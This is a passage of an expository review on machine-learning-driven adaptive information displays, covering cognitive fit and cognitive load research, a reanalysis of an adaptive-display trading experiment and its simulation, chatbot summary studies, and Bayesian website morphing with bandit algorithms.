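# Information displays that adapt to the decision-maker: how machine learning fits them to human cognition, and whether decisions improve

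## How the form of information affects decisions

A decision-support system is software that collects information and presents it to someone who has to make a decision. Examples include a dashboard of machine readings for a factory manager, a risk chart for a doctor, and a chatbot that answers questions about a company's accounts. The same facts can appear as a table, a graph, a paragraph, a highlighted record or a chat answer, and researchers call this form the information representation. Most systems use a fixed display, which has the same form for everyone in every situation. An adaptive display changes automatically, based on what the system infers about the person, the task or the information. Machine learning makes this inference easier because a model can learn from clicks, eye movements or past mistakes which form to show to whom.

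A display can adapt to its user without improving the user's decisions. The case for adaptive displays draws on research into how well a display suits a task (cognitive fit) and into the limits of working memory (cognitive load). It also depends on simple arithmetic about when switching between displays can work better than keeping one.

### Cognitive fit

In the 1970s and 1980s, researchers ran many experiments comparing tables with graphs, and the results disagreed. Montazemi and Wang (1988), in *The Effects of Modes of Information Presentation on Decision-Making*, reviewed 24 published studies and pooled the results of 16. Bar charts were only slightly better than tables on precision, and how line graphs compared with tables depended on the task. In 1991 Iris Vessey, an information-systems researcher, proposed that the results disagreed because researchers had not taken the task into account.

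The figures in the following example are invented, but they resemble the materials of an early experiment on the theory. *Decision making with visualizations* (Padilla et al., 2018) describes that experiment, which showed people a year of deposits and withdrawals.

| Month | Deposits ($ thousand) | Withdrawals ($ thousand) |
|---|---|---|
| January | 41 | 63 |
| February | 44 | 61 |
| March | 48 | 56 |
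| April | 56 | 49 |
| May | 59 | 47 |
| June | 64 | 42 |

The same data as a rough graph, with D for deposits and W for withdrawals:

```
 65 |  W                        D
 60 |       W              D
 55 |            W    D
 50 |            D    W
 45 |       D              W
 40 |  D                        W
    +------------------------------
      Jan  Feb  Mar  Apr  May  Jun
```

If someone asks how much customers withdrew in April, a reader of the table finds the row and reads 49. A reader of the graph finds the W above April, looks across to the axis and estimates about 50. If the question is whether deposits and withdrawals moved together over the half-year, and when one overtook the other, the graph shows the crossing between March and April at a glance. A reader of the table has to compare six pairs of numbers and remember whether each column was rising or falling.

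Vessey called questions about exact values symbolic and questions about relationships in the data spatial. Christiaens, Wets and Vanthienen (1998), in *Developing a Decision Support System Using the Cognitive Fit Approach*, explain how the display affects the way people answer them. A person solving a problem forms a mental picture of it from the display and the question. Tables emphasize individual values, which people extract analytically, one at a time, while graphs emphasize relationships, which people take in perceptually. Cognitive fit occurs when the display and the question require the same kind of processing, so that people can form the mental picture directly. Otherwise, they must first convert the data into another form or the question into one they can answer from the display. Conversion takes time and can introduce mistakes. Because people trade accuracy against effort, some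 will settle for a rough answer instead.

Vessey and Galletta (1991), in *Cognitive Fit*, tested this on 128 MBA students in two identical repeated-measures experiments, in which each student worked under several conditions. Students performed markedly better on symbolic questions when the display matched the question. They also did better when their own problem-solving skills matched the display and the task, but this extra benefit was small compared with the effect of matching display to task. A large proportion of the students could tell which kind of display suits which kind of problem, but as a group they preferred tables to graphs and symbolic problems to spatial ones.

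Vessey and Galletta concluded that giving individual managers the displays they want would do little for the speed or quality of their problem solving, and that designers should study tasks instead. This is an awkward starting point for personalised displays, because a system that learns a person's skills or tastes is going after the smaller effect. (MBA students presumably differ less in skill than the general public does, so the experiment may understate what skill can do.)

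The spatial half of the theory has less support. Wilson, Addo and colleagues (1994), in *The Joint Effects of Interactions between Data Display and Task Variables*, pointed out that Vessey and Galletta's students answered spatial questions more accurately from tables, contrary to the theory's prediction, whereas a 1992 experiment by Coll found graphs more accurate for very similar questions. Both differences were statistically strong. Vessey and Galletta suspected that their spatial questions were too easy for a graph to help. Wilson and colleagues then had 36 business students answer easy and hard questions of both types, symbolic and spatial, from tables and bar charts. Question type and difficulty both affected which display was faster, but neither significantly affected which was more accurate.

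Using the theory also requires identifying the task, which is difficult. Christiaens and colleagues interviewed the executives in charge of three quality-control laboratories at a chemical plant and tried to sort about 15 kinds of decision by their elementary steps. Reading a value was hard to distinguish from comparing two values, though this was harmless because both call for a table. Complex decisions mixed several steps, and time pressure could change which display was best for the same decision. An adaptive display has to sort decisions automatically, usually with much less evidence than an interview provides.

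### Cognitive load

Working memory, which holds what a person is currently thinking about, has room for only a few items. The educational psychologist John Sweller developed cognitive load theory from this limit, beginning in the 1980s. According to Eberhard's summary of the theory in *The effects of visualization on judgment and decision-making* (2021), people's performance depends on the load they experience while taking in information, and suffers when that load is too high.

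Cognitive load theory divides load into three kinds. Intrinsic load comes from the task itself. Comparing two trends, for example, means keeping more in mind than reading one number, whatever the display. Extraneous load comes from the task's presentation, such as a legend on another page or a table where the question calls for a graph. Germane load is effort that goes into learning, such as working out why withdrawals fell as deposits rose, so that the next set of accounts is easier to read. Sweller's later work treats germane load less as a separate quantity and more as the share of working memory that people devote to intrinsic load. A lack of cognitive fit is a source of extraneous load. However, a system that removes all effort may also remove the effort that people learn from.

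Load is hard to measure. Researchers usually use the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire on which people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. Many researchers average the six ratings. Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) did so in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, which reports an experiment comparing a chatbot with a dashboard. They acknowledge critics' objections that the questionnaire was not designed for modern software and that its convenience encourages people to use it without saying what it measures.

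Response times and errors are easy to record but ambiguous, since someone who answers slowly may be struggling or just careful. Padilla and colleagues recommend the dual-task method, in which people do the main task alongside a second one, such as remembering the directions of several arrows or counting backwards in threes. If either task suffers, the main task was using working memory. In 2018 they knew of only one study that had applied this method to decisions with visual displays. Pupils widen with mental effort, so an eye tracker can measure load continuously without interrupting anyone. But pupils also widen in dim light, and two displays rarely have the same brightness, so a difference in pupil size may not reflect effort.

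None of these standard measures distinguishes between the kinds of load. A designer who sees a high NASA-TLX average cannot tell whether the task was hard, the display was bad or the person was learning something.

Cognitive load theory gives one strong reason to adapt displays to the person, because help that reduces a novice's mental load can increase an expert's. In experiments with electrical trainees in the 1990s, Slava Kalyuga, Paul Chandler and John Sweller found that beginners learned better from circuit diagrams with explanations written into them, while more experienced trainees did better with the diagram alone. The experienced trainees already knew what the text explained, and reading it anyway took up working memory. Kalyuga, Sweller and colleagues later named this pattern the expertise reversal effect.

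It is unclear how far the effect carries over from teaching to decision-making. Padilla and colleagues list many studies in which visual displays, such as a grid of 100 small figures with ten coloured in place of "10%", helped people with weak numeracy or graph-reading skills. Their evidence on experts is patchier. In some studies experts did no better than novices, and in others they showed visual biases of their own. Figliè and colleagues expected managers with low data literacy to gain the most from a chatbot. The least literate group did score about 12 percentage points higher with the chatbot than with the dashboard, and the other groups showed no reliable difference, but the preplanned comparison between high and low literacy was not statistically significant. Finding that a display helps people less as their skill grows is weaker than finding that it starts to hinder them, and the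 difference matters a lot for adaptive displays, as the arithmetic below shows.

### Does fit work by lowering effort?

Vessey argued that when the form of information fits the task, people need less effort and so decide faster and more accurately. For more than 25 years, most researchers assumed this reduction in effort without measuring it. Bačić and Henry (2018) measured it in *Task-Representation Fit's Impact on Cognitive Effort*. Their 68 participants, all but one undergraduates, each did four tasks (simple and complex, symbolic and spatial) using either tables or graphs. After each task, they answered six questions about how hard they had worked, which gave an effort score from 1 to 7.

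On the complex tasks, participants' effort was lower when the display matched the task. Effort scores on the spatial task were 5.19 with graphs and 5.55 with tables. On the symbolic task, they were 4.84 with tables and 5.22 with graphs. On the simple tasks, neither difference was significant, and effort on the spatial task was slightly higher with graphs. Bačić and Henry concluded that matching the display to the task lowers effort only when the task is complex.

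The evidence for that conclusion is weak. They used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction, and got p-values of 0.034 and 0.031. An ordinary two-tailed test would double both, putting them above the usual 0.05 threshold. Their overall analysis also found no significant three-way interaction between complexity, task type and format (p = 0.25), so the data do not establish that fit matters more for complex tasks than for simple ones. There is better evidence for the broader result that, across all the tasks, the effect of format on effort depended on the type of task (p = 0.019), roughly as Vessey's theory implies.

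The link from effort to performance was weaker still. People who reported more effort took longer, but effort accounted for only about 5 or 6 per cent of the variation in time and did not predict accuracy. A follow-up analysis found that the matching display raised accuracy on both complex tasks, by 21 to 24 percentage points, so fit helped people get the right answer, but their reported effort does not explain how. This may be partly because one questionnaire item asks people whether they were careful about their answer, and a careful person may score high on "effort" and also be right more often. Bačić and Henry raise a similar possibility, that effort reflects both a bad display and a willingness to work through a hard problem, which have opposite effects on accuracy that cancel out.

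Two recent accounting dissertations also did not find that the type of graph affected performance through cognitive load. Granitto (2022), in *Are all pictures worth 1,000 words*, compared types of graph on data-analysis tasks, and Wellman (2026), in *Two Papers Exploring Cognitive Fit Theory and Data Visualization in Accounting*, compared bar with column graphs in a dashboard. Wellman found that people with better spatial ability were consistently faster and more accurate, while graph format had little direct effect. Bar and column graphs differ mainly in orientation, so this is a weak test of whether graph format matters.

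Reviews agree that the form of information affects decisions but disagree about how reliably. Eberhard, covering 133 studies, concludes that visual displays can improve both the quality and the speed of decisions, with more mixed effects on outcomes such as confidence. Padilla and colleagues find that people are fast and accurate when a display matches the task and their expectations, and that a mismatch slows them down and sometimes makes them less accurate. Bačić and Henry reviewed more than 50 papers on cognitive fit, the match between display and task, and describe the support for it on complex tasks as partial to contradictory. Taken together, the reviews suggest that fit improves speed fairly reliably but accuracy less so. How it works psychologically is still an open question.

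### The gain over the best fixed display

An adaptive display works in a loop: it records a signal from the user (the wording of a question, a pause, a glance, a run of errors), infers the situation from it, and chooses how to present the information. The situation might be a type of task, a level of skill, or a property of the information itself such as equivocality, where the same data support conflicting readings. It might also be a thinking style, though many psychologists doubt that people have stable ones. A display that users rearrange themselves is customisable rather than adaptive.

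To judge such a system, let *c* stand for a situation, *r* for a display, and *P(r, c)* for how well people perform with display *r* in situation *c*. Write E for the average over situations, weighted by how often each one arises. The gain over the best fixed display is then

$$G = \mathbb{E}_c\big[\max_r P(r,c)\big] - \max_r \mathbb{E}_c\big[P(r,c)\big] - L_{\text{misjudge}} - L_{\text{switch}}$$

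The formula starts with the performance of an ideal system that always knows the situation and shows the best display for it. It then subtracts the performance of the single display that does best on average. Finally, it subtracts what people lose when the system misjudges the situation and shows the wrong display, and what they lose by having to reorient themselves each time the display changes.

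Now suppose one display, *r\**, is best in every situation. The ideal system and the fixed design would both show *r\** every time, so the difference between their averages is zero, and the losses can only make the total negative. The difference is positive only when no single display is best everywhere, meaning that each one is worse than another in some situation that actually occurs. Otherwise, a system gains nothing from adapting, however good its inference.

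In *Risk Assessment in Peacekeeping*, Keller, Czienskowski and colleagues (2026) taught people to classify vehicles approaching a military checkpoint, using a risk table, a complete decision tree or a pared-down tree that lets the user stop as soon as a question settles the classification. All three give the same classifications when applied correctly. People learned the pared-down tree faster, applied it more accurately under time pressure and remembered it better later, regardless of their skill with statistics. On those averages, it makes sense to give everyone the pared-down tree, and there is little or nothing to gain from adapting the format to each user.

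Wilson and colleagues' experiment does have a crossover, and their published averages are enough to work through the formula. They recorded times in sixtieths of a second, converted here to seconds.

| Question | Time, table | Time, graph | Correct, table | Correct, graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact value, easy | 6.0 s | 10.2 s | 100% | 75% |
| Exact value, hard | 24.6 s | 20.7 s | 86% | 86% |
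| Comparison, easy | 6.8 s | 6.5 s | 97% | 100% |
| Comparison, hard | 36.6 s | 25.9 s | 58% | 58% |

If the four kinds of question come up equally often, the graph is the fastest fixed display, averaging 15.8 seconds against 18.5 for the table. An ideal adaptive system would show the table for easy exact-value questions and the graph for everything else, and would average 14.8 seconds. The gain, before losses, is about 1.1 seconds, or 7 per cent.

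Comparing the adaptive system with tables could greatly overstate the benefit of adaptation. The system saves 3.7 seconds per question over tables, but giving everyone graphs would save 2.7 of those seconds. Evaluations therefore have to compare it with the best fixed display rather than the one previously in use.

Choosing the wrong display adds 4.8 seconds on average in these data, so a system that erred on about 22 per cent of questions, spread evenly over the four kinds, would lose its 1.1-second advantage over giving everyone graphs. Even if the system never erred, an extra second of reorientation per question would cancel nearly all of that advantage. The 1.1 seconds is probably an overestimate, because the same 36 people were used both to choose the best display for each kind of question and to measure the gain. Some of the differences between displays, such as the 0.3 seconds on easy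 comparisons, may be due to chance. A fair test would choose the displays using one group of people and measure the gain on another.

A statistical interaction between display and situation is not enough to show that adapting the display would help, either. Figliè and colleagues gave 134 managers in manufacturing and related industries three tasks of rising complexity. The chatbot's advantage in reported workload shrank significantly between the easiest task and the hardest, but it did not vanish or reverse. A system that chose displays by workload alone would therefore show the chatbot every time and gain nothing by adapting to the task. For the same reason, help whose benefit only shrinks with expertise gives a system no reason to switch displays, unless the help has some drawback, whereas a true expertise reversal does.

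### Why the outcomes need separate reports

The best display can depend on what *P(r, c)* measures. In Wilson and colleagues' data, the best fixed display is the graph for speed and the table for accuracy, with tables averaging 85 per cent correct and graphs 80. Adapting the display to the question improves on the accuracy of tables by less than one percentage point, and that gain is due to one participant's mistake on one question.

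The managers in the chatbot experiment show the outcomes pulling apart within one task. On the hardest task, those with the chatbot reported a lower workload than those with the dashboard. They also took about 380 seconds against 339, and scored 47 per cent against 50. Neither of these last two differences was statistically clear, but there is certainly no sign that the lighter workload came with a faster or better decision. A company that surveyed only workload would have concluded that the chatbot was the better tool for its hardest decisions. (All participants did the tasks in the same order, easy to hard, so practice and fatigue may account for some of the change across tasks.)

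Speed and accuracy can conflict. In *Using Geographical Information Systems for Decision Making* (Dennis and Carte, 1998), people made geographic decisions using either maps or tables. When the decision depended on which areas bordered one another, people using maps were both faster and more accurate. When borders did not matter, they were still faster but less accurate. Averaging speed and accuracy into one score would hide this trade-off, and whoever chose the weights would implicitly decide how many mistakes to accept for each minute saved.

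People's preferences are even less closely tied to how well they perform. The students in Vessey and Galletta's study generally preferred tables to graphs, so a display that followed their preferences would have given them tables for spatial questions too. Clicks and sales have the same weakness, and may also reflect what the seller wanted from the decision. Learning should be measured separately, later and without the display, because help that makes a task effortless can leave a person no better at the next one.

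## The adaptive cognitive fit proposal and its trading experiment

Vessey's theory matches a display to the question a person has to answer but does not account for the condition of the information, so a graph of confirmed prices and a graph of rumoured prices count as the same display. In *Adaptive cognitive fit*, Samuel, Kashyap and colleagues (2022) argue that this gap matters more now that people make decisions from news feeds, social media and automated reports that contradict one another or may be false. They propose that AI should track the condition of the information and adapt the display to it. They also ran an experiment, and its published averages are detailed enough to calculate how much adapting the display gains over the best fixed display.

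### Information facets

Samuel and colleagues call a property of the information itself an information facet if it affects how people understand the information, whatever form it takes. Their main examples are equivocality (how far the information supports conflicting readings), veracity (how true it is) and overload (more of it than a person can process).

Suppose a company signs the largest contract in its history. One news item reports that production starts on Monday and that sales should rise by a fifth. Another reports the same start date, but adds that a rival is challenging the contract in court and that two analysts disagree about whether it will make any money. Both items are short paragraphs on the same web page, and the trader's task is the same for both: to decide whether to buy the shares. Cognitive fit theory does not distinguish between the two situations, though the second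 item is obviously harder to trade on.

To explain why, Samuel and colleagues draw on two older ideas in psychology. The first is that people usually process information with as little effort as they can, but think more carefully when something seems wrong. The second is that conflicting beliefs cause a discomfort called cognitive dissonance, which people try to reduce by working out which belief is right or by avoiding the matter. A display that helps people weigh conflicting readings should therefore be worth the extra effort when the news is equivocal, and less so when it is clear.

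They argue that a facet has this influence only when it is strong. Strong equivocality, for example, affects nearly everyone in the same way, whereas the effect of weak equivocality varies from person to person. If so, a system could adapt to the information without knowing anything about the reader.

### Four propositions and two loops

The framework consists of four propositions, which in plain words are:

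1. For a given task, a strong enough facet changes how well people perform.
2. The effect of a facet depends on the display, so a change in the information can change which display is best for the same task.
3. AI systems can learn from past performance to produce better and better displays as the information, the tasks and the available displays change.
4. By continually matching displays to information and tasks, AI systems make the best possible performance achievable.

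Proposition 1 is close to true by definition, because Samuel and colleagues define a facet partly as something that influences performance once it is strong enough. An experiment can still show that equivocality is such a facet. Adaptive displays depend on Proposition 2, which could mean only that equivocality hurts people more with one display than with another. A system has a reason to switch displays only under the stronger reading, that the best display changes when the information does.

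In Propositions 3 and 4, Samuel and colleagues describe two loops through which AI would choose the display. A feedback loop corrects errors after they happen. The system records how well people performed and works out how much they lost and with what kind of information. A feedforward loop tries to prevent errors by using what the system has learned to predict which display will work best for newly arrived information. On a trading desk, the system would estimate how equivocal an incoming news item was and choose a display. After the trader traded, the system would use the profit or loss to adjust its next choice.

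The system learns from each trader's profit, which shows how well the chosen display worked but not how the trader would have done with another. It must therefore sometimes show displays it currently rates as worse, or it cannot correct mistaken ratings. Bandit algorithms deal with this problem, but each such trial risks a lower profit. A working version would also need some way to judge how equivocal a text is before anyone has traded on it.

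For *Understanding Cognition in the Development of Artificial Intelligence-based Systems*, Wu-Gehbauer, Rosenkranz and Hennel interviewed data scientists, managers and users at a large telecommunications company. They argue that people normally adjust to software by learning how its inputs lead to its outputs, and that this becomes much harder when the software keeps learning. A display that changes for reasons the trader cannot see may have the same problem, which would add to the difficulty of switching.

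### The trading experiment

Samuel and colleagues tested propositions 1 and 2 on 85 undergraduates with no experience of electronic trading. The students used TraderEx, a simulator for teaching how markets work, to buy and sell a single stock. They could also sell it short, betting that its price would fall. After a demonstration and two practice rounds, each student traded through one simulated day, from 9:30 to 16:00, in 15 minutes of real time. Their goal was to make as much profit as possible. Everyone received course credit, and the top performers received cash.

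The experiment had a two-by-two, between-subjects design, so each student saw only one of four combinations of news and valuation model. The news appeared on a website beside the simulator and was either clear or equivocal. It matched a rise in the stock's price that the researchers had set in advance and mixed with random noise. Students estimated the day's closing price with one of two valuation models, which they had learned to use. The single-value model, which Samuel and colleagues call deterministic, gives one estimate. The probabilistic model gives several possible values, each with its likelihood. In a made-up example, a single-value model might put the closing price at $51, while a probabilistic one might give a 30 per cent chance of $44, a 50 per cent chance of $51 and a 20 per cent chance of $58.

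Average profits at the end of the day, with standard deviations in brackets, were as follows. (A standard deviation measures how widely individual results spread around the average. The published figures carry no currency.)

| | Single-value model | Probabilistic model |
|---|---|---|
| Equivocal news | −0.72 (11.27) | 5.13 (5.61) |
| Clear news | 8.19 (2.39) | 7.39 (0.81) |

Students with clear news made 7.78 on average, while those with equivocal news made 2.34. When the news was equivocal, students with the probabilistic model did significantly better than those with the single-value model, who lost money on average. Equivocal news reduced earnings more when students had only one estimate (interaction F = 5.66, p = 0.02).

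One of the five hypotheses was not supported. Samuel and colleagues expected students with the probabilistic model to do better with clear news than with equivocal news. They did better by 2.26, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). The researchers found this plausible, since the probabilities may have let students cope fairly well with equivocal news.

The variance of profits in the worst group is nearly 200 times that in the most consistent one, although the standard test assumes equal variances. This does not change the result for the interaction. Assuming groups of 20 to 23 students, which is consistent with the published averages, an approximate test that allows for unequal variances again gives a p-value of about 0.02.

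A more serious worry is that the two models gave students different amounts of information, whereas Vessey's tables and graphs held the same data. A list of possible prices with their likelihoods contains more information than a single price, so the students with the probabilistic model may have done better on equivocal news mainly because they knew more, rather than because of the model's form. Showing one group the likelihoods as a table and another group the same likelihoods as a graph would have been a cleaner test. The experiment also used only one stock, whose price rose, and measured profit from a single short day, which depends a good deal on luck.

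The trading experiment's data may be older than the theory. In *An Analysis of Technological Features Enabled Management of Information Facets*, a doctoral dissertation at the City University of New York, Samuel (2016) had already studied how equivocality interacts with overload and with deterministic and probabilistic models. The same university helped fund the trading experiment, and the 2022 paper acknowledges the dissertation's two advisers. If the experiment dates from that period, that would explain why it involves no AI.

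### What switching would add

Suppose that clear and equivocal news are equally common, and that a firm has to decide which valuation model to give its traders.

| Policy | Equivocal news | Clear news | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-value model for everyone | −0.72 | 8.19 | 3.74 |
| Probabilistic model for everyone | 5.13 | 7.39 | 6.26 |
| Perfect switching | 5.13 | 8.19 | 6.66 |

Perfect switching beats the best fixed display, the probabilistic model, by 0.40, or about 6 per cent. It would beat the single-value model by about 2.9, but 2.5 of that gain comes from giving everyone the probabilistic model.

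Even the 0.40 is uncertain. It is half of the 0.80 by which the single-value model beat the probabilistic one on clear news, a comparison that none of the five hypotheses covers. With groups of about 20, the published spreads give that difference a p-value of roughly 0.17 and a plausible range of about −0.4 to 2.0. If the true difference is zero or negative, switching displays has no benefit. The experiment therefore supports the weaker reading of proposition 2 fairly well but does not settle the stronger one. Samuel and colleagues treat the stronger reading as demonstrated, writing that a change in equivocality changes the best display and that the experiment shows the value of attending to facets over using fixed displays.

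A fairly low error rate would erase the gain, because one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. Showing the single-value model when the news is equivocal loses 5.85, compared with 0.80 for showing the probabilistic model when the news is clear. A system that misread 12 per cent of each kind of news would do no better than giving everyone the probabilistic model. A sensible system would switch to the single-value model only when it was at least 88 per cent sure that the news was clear.

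Real news is also less extreme than the news in the experiment. Raters scored the clear texts about 1.6 and the equivocal texts about 5.9 on a seven-point scale of equivocality. If the advantage of one model over the other changes linearly between those points, which nobody has checked, the single-value model is better only for texts that score below about 2.1. Most news that traders argue over would presumably score higher.

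The gain also depends on the mix of news. When clear news is more common than equivocal news, switching helps more often, and the gain peaks at about 0.70 when 88 per cent of the news is clear. Beyond that point, the single-value model becomes the best fixed display and the gain falls.

The failed hypothesis is rather informative because the probabilistic model performed tolerably under equivocal news and nearly matched the single-value model under clear news, which leaves an adaptive system little to improve. Profits also varied less with the probabilistic model in both situations, which a firm might value for its own sake. Clarifying the news would have helped traders more than any choice of display. It was worth 2.26 to those with the probabilistic model and 8.91 to those with the single-value model. But some news can't be clarified because the facts are unsettled.

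### The simulation

No participant saw a display chosen by a machine. To support propositions 3 and 4, Samuel and colleagues used a computer simulation instead. They drew 4,000 random profit figures from normal distributions (bell curves) modelled on the experiment, 1,000 for each of its four conditions. They then ran a clustering algorithm, which sorted the figures into groups without using their condition labels. Its groups matched the original conditions for 98.6 per cent of the figures, above the researchers' target of 95 per cent. They write in their abstract that the simulation "establishes the viability of using AI to improve human performance".

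The students' real profits overlap far too much between groups for that kind of accuracy. Students who had equivocal news and the single-value model made an average profit of −0.72, with a standard deviation of 11.27. If their profits follow a bell curve, about two thirds of them fall between −12.0 and 10.6, a range that includes the averages of the other three groups. A student who made a profit of 7 most likely had clear news and the probabilistic model, but the chance is only about 64 per cent. There is a 22 per cent chance that the student had clear news and the single-value model, and a 14 per cent chance that the news was equivocal.

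The best possible sorting rule assigns each profit to the condition most likely to have produced it. Applied to four bell curves with the published averages and standard deviations, this rule is right about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. A clustering algorithm cannot be expected to do better, because it also has to discover the curves. Samuel and colleagues do not report the standard deviations they used to generate their figures. If they kept the experiment's averages, the two clear-news groups are only 0.80 apart, and those groups would need a standard deviation of about 0.2 for errors to be as rare as they were. In the experiment, their standard deviations were 2.39 and 0.81.

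Even if the sorting had worked on real profits, the system could not use it to choose a display. Each of the four conditions combines a kind of news with a valuation model, and the model shown is already known. Choosing a display requires determining how equivocal the news is before the trader acts, when there is no profit to sort. It also requires information on which model works better for that kind of news, which in the simulation comes only from the averages the researchers put in.

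Learning the better display from real profits would be slow. Given the published spreads, a study would need about 80 people in each group to reliably detect the single-value model's 0.80 advantage on clear news. Samuel and colleagues also suggest that the same approach could personalise displays. If one trader's profits varied from day to day as much as profits varied between students, the system would need about 160 days of clear news to learn which model was better for that trader, and it would use the worse one on half of those days.

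A direct test would randomly assign traders to the single-value model, the probabilistic model or an adaptive system that reads each news item and picks between the two. The test would use news items the system had not seen before. To show that adaptation helps, traders using the adaptive system would have to outperform those using the probabilistic model.

Samuel and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They call for data from real organisations and exchanges, and for checks of whether the interaction holds with other displays in other fields. They describe the experiment as one of many possible illustrations of the framework, and warn that effect sizes may differ between domains. They could not vary the task, so the claim that equivocality matters regardless of the task rests on trading alone. Veracity, uncertainty and overload remain untested. They also say researchers still need to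 study how machine learning could put the framework to use, a more modest position than the one in their abstract.

### Summaries for predictable and unpredictable information

Quan and Chin (2026), in *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty*, ran a later experiment that is relevant to the stronger reading of proposition 2. They varied one property of the information, how predictably important facts turned up during a search, and looked at whether the best form of help changed with it.

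The researchers started from fuzzy-trace theory, which holds that people remember both the gist of what they learn (its essential meaning) and the verbatim detail. Participants chose between two options by clicking to reveal one fact at a time about either of them. They could take notes, and a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini would summarise the notes on request and then ask what they still needed to know. Some participants got gist summaries, others got verbatim ones, and a control group had no chatbot. In the researchers' example, one apartment costs $1,350 a month plus $150 for amenities, and the other costs $1,050 plus $250 for utilities and parking. The verbatim summary lists these figures along with the other details. The gist summary leaves out the figures and describes one apartment as cheaper with eco-friendly features and the other as safer and closer to campus.

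The facts came in three orders. In the most predictable, the most important facts came first and the rest followed in declining importance. In another, moderately important facts came first, then less important ones, then the most important, so anyone who stopped early missed the most important facts. In the least predictable, importance varied at random. Each participant made one choice with each order.

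Quan and Chin ran a preliminary study online and then a main study under supervision, each with 54 people. In the main study, participants started each choice with 120 points, lost 3 points for every fact they revealed, and earned 50 points for picking the better option, as defined by the researchers' importance scores.

People with the chatbot chose the better option about 18 percentage points more often than the control group, and the benefit was larger when the order was random. Averaged over the three orders, gist and verbatim summaries led to almost the same accuracy (a coefficient of −0.01). But the difference between them depended on the order (−0.34, p < 0.05), and Quan and Chin report that gist summaries helped more when the order was random.

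Each form therefore seems to work better with some orders. If the coefficients are plain differences in the proportion of correct choices, gist was ahead by about 22 percentage points with the random order and behind by about 12 with each of the other two. If the three orders were equally common, a system that always picked the right form would then be about 7 percentage points more accurate than the best fixed form, before any losses.

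That estimate is fragile. Each group had 18 people, so a 22-point lead with the random order amounts to about four people's choices. In the preliminary study, the difference between gist and verbatim depended instead on which of the two structured orders people saw, but in the main study that effect was small and not significant. The direction of the estimate is also hard to check from the tables. Quan and Chin report a positive coefficient for gist versus verbatim where gist users were more confident, and a negative one where gist users asked for more summaries, so readers can't tell from the sign alone which group did better.

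People with the chatbot revealed about nine more facts per choice than the control group and lost 28 points for doing so. Their extra accuracy gained them only about 9 points on average, before any bonus for spotting the most important facts. In the main study, gist users were more confident than verbatim users, by 0.74 on a seven-point scale, but no more accurate overall. Quan and Chin also expected gist summaries to help people stop searching at the right time, but almost the same proportion did so with gist (44 per cent) as with verbatim (42 per cent).

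Each participant received summaries in one fixed form, and Quan and Chin describe the chatbot as a proof of concept rather than an adaptive system. To adapt as they recommend, a system would have to know whether the important facts were arriving in a predictable order. That may be feasible when the system ranks the facts itself, as a search engine does. It is much harder when someone gathers facts from many places, which is when people are most likely to need help.

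Yang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Fit Matters*, tested whether a chatbot's answers work better when their form matches how distant a task feels. In the study, 464 people planned trips that were soon or far off, and nearby or far away. The answers they received were either concrete (with details such as opening hours and prices) or abstract, and came with or without images. People rated matched answers, meaning concrete ones for near trips and abstract ones for distant trips, as more useful, easier to use and more credible, and felt more confident after reading them. Concrete answers increased cognitive load, but people still rated them better for near trips. These are all users' own judgments, so they do not show whether anyone planned a better trip. A system could often tell how distant a trip is from the request alone, so it would not need a profile of the user.

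Yang and colleagues compare matched answers with mismatched ones, which overstates what an adaptive system would add. With two formats and two equally common situations, the results of the two fixed formats average to the midpoint between the matched and mismatched results. The better fixed format is therefore at least halfway to the matched result, and an adaptive system can improve on it by at most half of the gap. In the trading experiment, the gap was 3.3 and the gain over the better fixed format was 0.4.

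## Websites and advertisements that match a visitor's thinking style

*Website Morphing* (Hauser, Urban and colleagues, 2009) describes a website that changes its look after a few clicks to suit the way the visitor seems to think. The marketing researchers developed it with BT Group, the British telecoms company, to sell broadband plans. The site could choose its own display, which no machine did in the trading experiment 13 years later.

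The method relies on cognitive styles, which some psychologists regard as lasting preferences in how people take in and weigh information. On this view, an analytic person wants all the details and a holistic person wants the main point, while an impulsive person decides quickly and a deliberative one explores the options first. Hauser and colleagues used four such pairs of styles, which gave 16 types of visitor. They built eight designs of the site by varying three things: whether it used pictures and graphs or text and audio, whether it gave more information or less, and whether it showed a few recommended plans or all of them. In one design, a technology-magazine editor compares plans on ten characteristics, with a bar chart of prices. In another, a typical user talks the visitor through a shorter comparison on four characteristics.

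### Inferring a style from clicks

Before the system can read clicks, researchers ask a sample of people to explore the site and fill in a questionnaire about their cognitive style. They then estimate how much each type of visitor likes each kind of link. If $c_j$ lists the features of link $j$ and $\omega_r$ holds the weights that type $r$ gives to those features, the chance that a visitor of type $r$ clicks link $j$ is

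$$P(j \mid r) = \frac{e^{c_j \cdot \omega_r}}{\sum_{l} e^{c_l \cdot \omega_r}}$$

where the sum covers all the links the visitor could have clicked. The system gives a new visitor the same chance of being each type as in the sample. After every click, it multiplies each type's probability by the chance that this type would have made that click, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. This is Bayes' rule.

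Here is an example with invented numbers and only two types. Half of all visitors are analytic and half holistic. The first page offers a table of every plan, which 70 per cent of analytic visitors and 40 per cent of holistic visitors click. A new visitor clicks it, so

$$P(\text{analytic}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.7}{0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.4} = 0.64$$

The visitor then opens a page of technical details, as 60 per cent of analytic visitors and 30 per cent of holistic ones would. This raises the probability that the visitor is analytic to 0.78. A click that is more common among holistic visitors would lower it.

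BT's version waits for about ten clicks and then changes the site at most once. Each visitor decides only once whether to buy, so if the site changed repeatedly, the researchers could not tell which design had influenced that decision. Frequent changes might also confuse visitors.

### Choosing a design while still learning

Knowing a visitor's type is useful only if the system also knows which design sells best to that type. With 16 types and eight designs, there are 128 purchase probabilities to learn. The system learns them with a bandit algorithm, which sometimes tries designs that look worse so far. (The name comes from a gambler facing several slot machines, or one-armed bandits, with unknown payouts.)

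For each combination of type and design, the system keeps a count of purchases, $\alpha$, and of visits without a purchase, $\beta$, each with a small starting value. Its estimate of the purchase probability is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. In 1979 the statistician John Gittins showed how to add the right amount of credit for what further trials could teach. His method compares the uncertain design with an imaginary one whose purchase probability, $G$, is known exactly:

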